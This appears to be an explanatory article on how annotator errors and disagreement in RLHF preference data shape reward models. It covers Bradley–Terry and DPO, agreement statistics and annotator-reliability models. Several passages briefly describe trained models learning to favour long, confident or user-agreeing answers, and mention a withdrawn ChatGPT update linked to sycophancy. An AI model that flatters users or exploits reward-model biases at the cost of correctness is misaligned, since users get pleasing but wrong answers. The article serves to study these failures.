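# How annotation failures reach reward models and the values AI systems learn

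## How human judgments become a reward model and shape a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing, and at that stage it reproduces whatever the writing contains, including bad advice. Developers then pay people, called annotators, to compare answers and pick the better one, though an annotator can also be another language model. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The finished model's learned values, meaning what it consistently favors in its behavior, depend in part on what the annotators favored.

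Annotators make mistakes and disagree with one another. Some mistakes have almost no effect among thousands of other labels, while others change the reward model's scores and then the trained model's behavior. How much a mistake matters depends on its kind and on the calculation that turns annotators' choices into scores.

### One pair, from prompt to label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response 1 gives the right figure in two sentences. Response 2 gives a figure that is too high, in five friendly paragraphs with tips on containers and reheating. The prompt, the two responses and a label marking the better one make up a preference pair.

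The person who labels a pair of responses is usually not the person who wrote the prompt. Most of the prompts used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came from customers trying out OpenAI's models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers told annotators to infer what the customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that an annotator reading only the prompt might misread what the customer wanted.

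Companies publish little about how they collect human judgments. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls data collection one of the method's most opaque parts and cites NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public ones with human judgments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* how they made the latest one, which has over 40,000 samples. They took prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Lambert advises taking both responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently. Either way, the preferred response only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

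Annotators follow written guidelines that tell them what "better" means. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked annotators of code to check whether a response had enough comments and followed established style. Their annotators could search the web but not use language models. Each marked a preference on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero, and justified it in a sentence or two.

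Three to five people labeled each sample. Wang and colleagues dropped any sample that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For the rest, they kept the three scores closest to each other, dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise used the rounded average. If five annotators score the rice pair +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, the three closest scores average 1.67, and the pair enters the dataset as a +2 for the long, wrong answer. This discards the scores of the two dissenters, who may have been the only ones who looked up the figure.

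Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise labels. This method is fast, but the labels are not independent, so one inattentive ranking can spoil many of them.

### From labels to scores to behavior

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To fit that number to the labels, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that an annotator prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂, given prompt *x*, is

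$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to both responses changes nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

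$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all pairs, with *y*<sub>w</sub> the response labeled better and *y*<sub>l</sub> the other. If the reward model already puts the winner 2 points ahead, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the label names the wrong response as better (a label flip), the same pair adds 2.13, so a flip on a clear-cut pair pulls hard on the scores.

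The last step needs no human labels at all. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. If the reward model has learned from the rice pair and others like it to score long, friendly answers highly, the policy will produce more of them on every topic.

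Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this goal to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For the policy that best meets the goal under a given reward, the reward for a response equals, up to a constant for each prompt, β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model. Substituting this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model.

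### What the formula takes for granted

Both routes rest on the same formula. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) worked out one set of conditions under which the formula correctly describes annotators' choices. Under these conditions, every response to a prompt has a fixed score. An annotator comparing two responses adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution that is the same for all prompts and responses.

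The formula gives each response a single score, so it can't represent the difference between a reader who wants only the figure for rice and one who is glad of the storage tips. It also can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences are circular when different qualities decide different comparisons.

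The formula also treats annotators as interchangeable, since it has no term for who did the labeling. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant that multiplies the score gap by each annotator's reliability. At a gap of 2, an annotator with reliability 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, one with reliability 0.5 does so 73% of the time, and one with reliability 0 does so 50% of the time. The plain formula averages over all of them. The problem is harder if annotators differ in what they want as well as in how careful they are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that choices between two responses cannot identify the mix of preferences in the pool, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more.

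Finally, the chance of an error depends only on the score gap. At a gap of 2, annotators choose the lower-scoring response 12% of the time, whether the subject is rice or tax law and whether the pair comes at the start or end of a shift.

Nobody believes all these assumptions are literally true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists similar ones and adds that real preferences often violate them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so a formula that gets the exact percentages wrong can still work. That seems right for picking the best of several answers, but it is less clearly right for policy training, where the size of a reward gap determines how far the policy will move from its starting point to gain the higher reward. Still, a failed assumption is more worrying if it reverses the order of two responses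 than if it changes 88% to 80%.

Some evidence suggests that annotators within a well-chosen team are roughly exchangeable. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. But all five groups came from a team of about 40 contractors, most of whom had passed the same screening test, so we can infer little about the wider public from the small drop.

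In reward modeling, each response also typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, Sun and colleagues report that 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, shared more than 1.7 million votes, and each model took part in over 26,000 contests on average. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a response's score, so the reward model has to rely on features that many responses share, such as length, tone, vocabulary and, if it can detect it, correctness. Stray errors on similar pairs can therefore cancel out, but the reward model learns errors that correlate with a feature as a preference for that feature.

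### Three kinds of failure

An annotator who misclicks or briefly loses attention makes a random error, one unrelated to anything in the responses. Random errors average out. If each annotator is wrong one time in five, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. Reward model training also averages out random errors across pairs, but it needs more data to do so.

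Systematic error favors some feature of the responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an annotator who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong, and Lambert adds length, formatting and agreement with the user's own opinions. If most annotators favor the long rice answer because it looks thorough, a majority vote will favor it too, and a hundred thousand more labels will only measure the bias more precisely. The Bradley–Terry formula can't correct this bias, because a bonus that every annotator gives to length has the same effect on the labels as a true score that rises with length.

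In other cases, there was no definite right answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can be careful and pass any test that repeats questions to check for consistency, but their labels conflict because they are measuring different things. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar conflict across their whole project. They put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluation. When a user requests something harmful, these different priorities can produce opposite labels for the same pair, both of them correct.

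Whether a label is a mistake also depends on the annotators' role, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that developers rarely specify. If annotators stand in for the designers, a label is wrong when the designers would have chosen differently, and they may overrule it. If annotators supply evidence about a fact, a label is wrong when it conflicts with that fact, regardless of what the designers think. If a representative group of annotators has the authority to decide how a system should behave, a dissenting vote is not an error.

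All three failures can look the same in a dataset, as one label that differs from its neighbors, but they need quite different remedies. Collecting more labels helps with random error but not with the other two. Systematic error calls for changes to the task, the annotators or the reward model, while an undefined target requires someone to decide what the model should do. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many tasks, particularly those with a clear difference in quality between the responses, plausibly have a shared criterion and stable opinions behind the labels, and that disagreement on these tasks is mostly random. They worry about value-laden questions. The categories also overlap, because an annotator without a clear criterion may fall back on length or tone.

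### Who does the labeling now

The first general-purpose preference datasets came from crowd workers and volunteers, with what Wang and colleagues describe as limited quality controls. By 2025 the work had shifted considerably towards contracted specialists. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, recruited through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. The vendors required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more on platforms such as Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys.

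Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers. One of them, a former journalist, joined a project of several hundred people without learning whose model it was or what the data was for. This secrecy makes it harder for workers to guess what the client would consider a good answer.

Anthropic also relies on outside vendors. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers from data platforms do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of these people could hold open conversations with the models, so the number of preference labels is unknown but certainly smaller than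 the number of exchanges.

Ordinary users also provide feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, then withdrew it within days (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback among the possible training data for its recent models, along with synthetic data from other models. Language models also label preference pairs, which is far cheaper than hiring people. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

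A program can judge some tasks by running a piece of code or comparing a sum with the known answer, and developers now train heavily on such automatically checked rewards. For other tasks they use human preferences, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the subject, describes as suited to questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which of two replies is kinder. OpenAI's list of what its reward signals cover includes both correctness and qualities such as helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

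Experts increasingly write grading criteria instead of choosing between two responses. 凤凰网 describes AI companies paying professionals to set out in detail what counts as good work in their field, because no objective test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. On the former journalist's project, people spent several hours per task writing a sample question, an ideal answer and a long list of what made it ideal. Grading against such a list relies less on one person's snap choice and more on whoever wrote the list, since an omission affects every response graded with it.

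## Measuring how far annotators agree

Developers rarely know the right label for a preference pair, but they can check whether people who judged the same pair gave the same label. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. With two options, two annotators who chose by coin toss would match half the time, so several other measures subtract the agreement expected by chance.

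### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, compares two annotators who labeled the same items:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

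Suppose two annotators mark 100 responses as safe or unsafe and agree on 80 of them. If each calls half the responses safe, *P*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If each calls 90 of them safe, *P*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02/0.18, or about −0.11. The negative kappa reflects a real disagreement, because these totals are possible only if the annotators agree on 80 safe responses and never flag the same response as unsafe. A developer who wants to find unsafe responses would learn almost nothing from such labels.

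In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, all three annotators agreed on 84% of items in one set of binary labels, yet kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.88 on the same labels. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, explains that AC1's estimate of chance agreement is more stable when one label dominates. The low kappa matters more if the rare label is the one the developer needs.

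Choices between two responses mostly avoid this problem, because each position wins about equally often if the order is random. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no clear winner in the rest. With an even split and no ties, kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so 63% agreement becomes 0.26 and 72.6% becomes 0.45.

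### Ties, strengths and missing labels

Plain kappa treats "slightly better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and its quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. On a scale from −3 to +3, labels of −3 and +3 get a weight of 36, while +2 and +3 get a weight of 1. Labels of +1 and +3 get a weight of 4, and so do −1 and +1, although only the first two annotators agree on which response is better. The standard Bradley–Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference, so a weighted kappa doesn't measure how often annotators would have supplied contradictory training labels.

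Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators and estimates chance from the overall share of each label. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between labels, so alpha can handle graded ratings of preference strength with a tie in the middle.

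| Measure | Annotators per item | Graded labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | No | Yes, using shared items |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Yes | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Any fixed number | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes | Yes |

Alpha is therefore the best fit for most preference datasets, where many annotators each label a few pairs. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses weighted Cohen's kappa, because few of its roughly 1,000 annotators had labeled the same samples. That seems an equally good reason to use alpha.

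How ties are counted can change the result a lot, whatever the measure. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, with two students labeling each pair. The two students gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. The figure rises to 81% if every pair on which either student had no preference is counted as agreement. Weighted kappa on the same answers was 0.40.

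### Published agreement rates

The best-known figures are old, and they do not all measure the same thing. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired labelers agreed 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement, so the 46%, corrected for chance, is equivalent to about 64% on a choice between two. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers choosing between two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, excluding answers that expressed indifference. On one subset, the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

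Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so more carefully chosen labelers don't necessarily agree more often.

The often-quoted 63% comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) and measures agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowd workers, not among the crowd workers. The sample was about 320 pairs, and the researchers suspected it was a poor one because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. They had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and had not selected workers for agreement. The gap between 63% and 73% is therefore weak evidence about which company had the better annotators.

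More recent agreement rates depend heavily on what annotators are asked. Crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Students labeling pairs for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgments and 86% of harmlessness judgments. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on legal answers, but checked only 5% of its 1,331 pairs. With fewer than 70 pairs checked, the true rate could be ten points higher or lower.

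Some studies correct for agreement expected by chance. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people compare 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues and found a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52 and an ordinal alpha of 0.59. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 pairs of videos, after calibration rounds that continued until agreement stopped changing.

Filtering affects measured agreement even more. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed weighted kappa for two datasets with every annotation kept. It was 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers (*ResponseRank*, 2025). It was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, with preferences derived from the difference between two helpfulness ratings. The HelpSteer2 team reported 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings themselves,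 after they and their vendor had excluded about half of all annotations.

For the preference labels on the same prompts, weighted kappa was 0.489 before filtering. Keeping only the three closest scores, the filter later used for HelpSteer3-Preference, raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report 0.890 after filtering. Such gains come from selecting labels that agree, which would produce agreement even from noise. If five people toss coins, at least three coins always match, and keeping those three gives 100% agreement. The effect is much milder in HelpSteer2, where most samples had only three labels. Still, the filtered figures measure agreement only among the labels that were kept, so comparing 0.890 with MultiPref's 0.268 would not show which annotators agreed more.

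### From agreement to accuracy

If two annotators choose between two responses, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 63% then means each annotator is right about 75.5% of the time, and agreement of 72.6% means about 83.6%. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, uses the three-option version of the formula to calculate 83.9% accuracy from 71.7% agreement.

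The formula has to assume, among other things, that annotators do better than chance, because two people who are each right only 24.5% of the time would also agree 63% of the time. It also assumes that annotators are equally skilled, which is doubtful for Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowd workers were right about 66% of the time.

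The formula can also overstate accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose everyone gets 44% of pairs right because the answer is obvious and tosses a coin on the rest. They will agree 72% of the time, but their accuracy will also be 72%, not the 83% the formula gives. The summarization data allow a rough test. If all pairs were equally hard, and researchers were as accurate as labelers, a majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeler. In the coin-toss case, the majority would do no better than a single labeler. The observed figure was 77%, which suggests that most of the disagreement in those data can be averaged out by combining labels.

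Neither this test nor a similar one in *TripScore* can detect a bias that every annotator shares. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the longer response is worse but every annotator picks it, while on the other 80% each annotator is independently right 90% of the time. Any two annotators would agree on about 86% of all pairs, and the formula would put their accuracy at 92% when it is actually 72%. The formula measures how consistently annotators apply whatever standard they share, but it can't show whether that standard is right.

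### Why high agreement can mislead and low agreement can be harmless

Annotators do share errors in practice. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Few people check links, and a second annotator who doesn't check them will agree with the first. Language models may share more errors than people do. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 pairs, well above the rate for human annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that a similar pattern in their data may reflect bias and a lack of diversity.

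Low agreement may mean only that the two responses were about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two summaries of a post about a road trip that split 22 votes evenly, and another pair on which all 22 votes went the same way. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found the same pattern when they compared GPT-4's labels with the original human labels. GPT-4 matched the human label 95.6% of the time on pairs that ten reward models, on average, scored furthest apart, and 54.4% of the time on pairs they scored almost equally.

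People also change their own answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested ten participants and found that 68% of their answers stayed on the same side after three days. Some people also want different things from a response.

A developer who keeps only the pairs with the highest agreement may be left with mostly easy ones. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, ahead of the highest-agreement set, and the lowest-agreement set did clearly worst. Their test pairs were a random sample, which probably favored the mixed set. But OpenAI's team had also found that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not improve its reward models.

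### The limit that noisy test labels set

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it gives the higher score to the response that a person preferred. If the person is sometimes wrong, even a perfect reward model will lose points. With a test label that is right with probability *q*, and a reward model that is right with probability *m* and makes independent errors, the measured accuracy is

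$$mq + (1-m)(1-q)$$

A perfect model would match an annotator's labels as often as the annotator is right, which is *q*. If annotators agree with each other 72.6% of the time and are each right 83.6% of the time, a perfect model would match them 83.6% of the time, because only one person's errors would cause disagreements instead of two people's. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) therefore put the limit too low when it hypothesized that the agreement between annotators is roughly the most a classifier can achieve. James also cites work arguing against treating agreement as a hard ceiling. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did.

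On the same assumptions, the 72.4% measured accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%, roughly that of a single labeler. Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models, so a real improvement of ten points would appear as less than seven.

Collecting more labels per test pair raises the limit. If each annotator is right 83.6% of the time, a majority of three is right about 93% of the time. For MultiPref, *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen label per pair but tests against the majority label. For one of its checks, *RMB* kept only pairs on which all three annotators agreed, which gives cleaner labels but removes many of the hard cases.

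The limit doesn't always matter. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, but its best model scores only 86.13%, so better labels would do little to raise that score. It also points out that accuracy much above 97.1% would mean agreeing with the labelers' errors. Reward models are at particular risk of this because their training and test labels often come from the same people. If those people favor long answers, a reward model that has learned to favor them too will score higher on the test.

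## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

An agreement rate describes a group of annotators as a whole, but some may be much more reliable than others. A majority vote gives someone who checks every claim the same weight as someone who skims. A developer who knew how often each annotator was right could give the more accurate ones more weight, but measuring that seems to require the correct labels, which the developer doesn't have. Since the 1970s, statisticians have dealt with this by estimating the correct labels and each annotator's accuracy together.

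### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) is about measuring errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. In one of its datasets, described in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

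The model assumes that every item has an unobserved true label. For a preference pair, the label could be A, B or a tie. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The table describes habits as well as accuracy, so it can represent an annotator who might recognize clear winners but never call a tie. The model also assumes that, given an item's true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

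The fitting method, called expectation–maximization (EM), alternates between two steps. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write them out for preference pairs. The first step takes the current confusion matrices as given and computes the probability that pair *i* has true label *t*:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

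Here *y*ᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s label for the pair, *C*⁽ʲ⁾ is that annotator's confusion matrix, and π is the overall share of each true label. The product covers everyone who labeled the pair. The second step takes these probabilities as given and recalculates the matrices and shares:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_{it}$$

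The sums in the first formula cover the pairs that annotator *j* labeled. A pair that is 70% likely to be an A counts as 0.7 of an A. Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". Repeating its steps never makes the observed labels less probable, but it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, ties are impossible, and each response is equally likely to be better. The first annotator picks A and the other two pick B. If A is better, this split has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be better, which gives it a probability of 0.8. The first annotator's vote outweighs the other two combined on every pair, so weighted voting is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for majority voting.

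EM has to estimate those percentages. If it starts by treating the majority vote as correct, the first annotator matches it on 82% of pairs and the others on 76%, so they look similarly reliable. This gives a probability of 0.31 that the lone vote is right. With enough data for every voting pattern to appear as often as expected, further passes raise the probability to 0.41, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.495. It exceeds 0.5 on the sixth pass and eventually settles at 0.8.

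### Why it takes three annotators

All the information comes from who agrees with whom. If two annotators are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each is equally accurate on both responses, their agreement rate *A*₁₂ satisfies

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

In the example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. These three rates are enough to solve for the three accuracies. For the first annotator, (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so *p*₁ is 0.9. With only two annotators, 58% agreement could mean accuracies of 90% and 60%, or 70% for both.

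Walter and Irwig also find that at least three annotators are needed when there are two labels and each annotator has a separate error rate for each label. Three annotators give seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies to estimate them from, while two give five unknowns and only three frequencies. The minimum is still three with more than two labels. A fourth annotator gives more frequencies than unknowns, which makes it possible to test how well the model fits.

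Fewer annotators can be enough if the analyst adds outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fits the model to two labelers, both language models. It sets the starting values from 400 human labels and uses a prior that assumes each labeler is more often right than wrong.

Even with three annotators, the analyst has to assume that they mostly do better than chance. The estimates also need a lot of data. With 1,000 shared pairs, the 52% agreement rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the analyst can't distinguish it from coin tossing.

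Estimation is harder for preference datasets because they have many annotators who each label a small part of the data. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that Dawid and Skene's original method did not guarantee a unique answer, especially when many labels are missing. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes later proofs of uniqueness, some for annotators with a single accuracy figure and others for full confusion matrices, using statistics on three annotators at a time.

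### What later models add

The original model treats all pairs with the same true label as equally hard. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, which adds a difficulty for each item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}$$

The annotator's ability is α, and β is positive and larger for easier items. This model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry variant that multiplies the score gap by the annotator's reliability. A mistake on an easy item lowers an annotator's estimated ability more than a mistake on a hard item does.

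In a simulation with 50 labelers and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The reported ratio of good to bad labelers is 25 to 1, but majority voting would almost never fail with so many good labelers. The ratio is probably reversed, since 25 bad labelers for every good one would give majority voting an error rate close to the reported 11.2%. When labelers had to tell genuine smiles from polite ones in 160 real photographs, GLAD matched expert labels 78% of the time and majority voting 72%.

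*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model in which an annotator either gives the correct label for an item or picks one from a personal habit that ignores the item, such as always choosing the first option. The model estimates how often each annotator does each. It assumes that people who try are always right, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic but adopts because a simpler model is less likely to fit coincidences in the data. Under this assumption, someone who tosses a coin on half the items would still be right 75% of the time when there are two options.

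Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks with known answers. The best version's trust scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with annotators' true accuracy on every task, while each annotator's average Cohen's kappa had a correlation of between 0.13 and 0.80. Using MACE instead of majority voting raised the share of correct labels from 90% to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another. It made no difference on the third, where majority voting was already 99% correct. Identifying weak annotators doesn't necessarily improve the labels much, because the other annotators in a reasonably good crowd outvote them.

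Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, put reliability inside the Bradley–Terry formula. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives annotator *k* a probability η of agreeing with the true preference:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

At η = 1 this is the ordinary formula. At η = 0.5 the scores cancel out, so a spammer's labels have no effect. Below 0.5, the model treats the annotator as wrong more often than right and reverses their votes. Chen and colleagues suggest starting either by assuming that every annotator is perfect, which works if most are good, or by using a few questions with known answers.

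In GLAD, even a mediocre annotator gets the easiest items right, whereas in Crowd-BT an annotator with η = 0.9 errs about 10% of the time even when the score gap is large. Crowd-BT therefore describes misclicks better. It also limits the damage from a flipped label. At a score gap of 5, a flip adds 5.0 to the ordinary reward model loss but only 2.25 to the Crowd-BT loss. However, Crowd-BT was built to rank a fixed set of objects that appear in many comparisons, so a reward model has to supply the scores when responses appear only once.

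### When the careful annotator gets the low score

Each of these models infers the true label from the pattern of agreement, which works only if annotators' mistakes are independent. Suppose that in the earlier example the two weaker annotators never check facts and both pick whichever response looks more polished. They are still right 60% of the time, but now they always agree. The best-fitting solution puts their accuracy at 100% and the careful annotator's at 58%. More pairs only increase the model's confidence in these estimates. Anthropic's crowd workers who preferred responses with broken links could have produced this kind of pattern.

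Walter and Irwig give a real example in which three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men. They used the model to estimate that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases of thickening in the lining of the lungs. The second radiologist may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but the results are also consistent with the other two making the same mistakes. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to share errors, and warn that shared errors make everyone's error rates look too low. Researchers can test for such problems if they have four or more readers, but the test often misses them, and a bad fit doesn't show which assumption failed.

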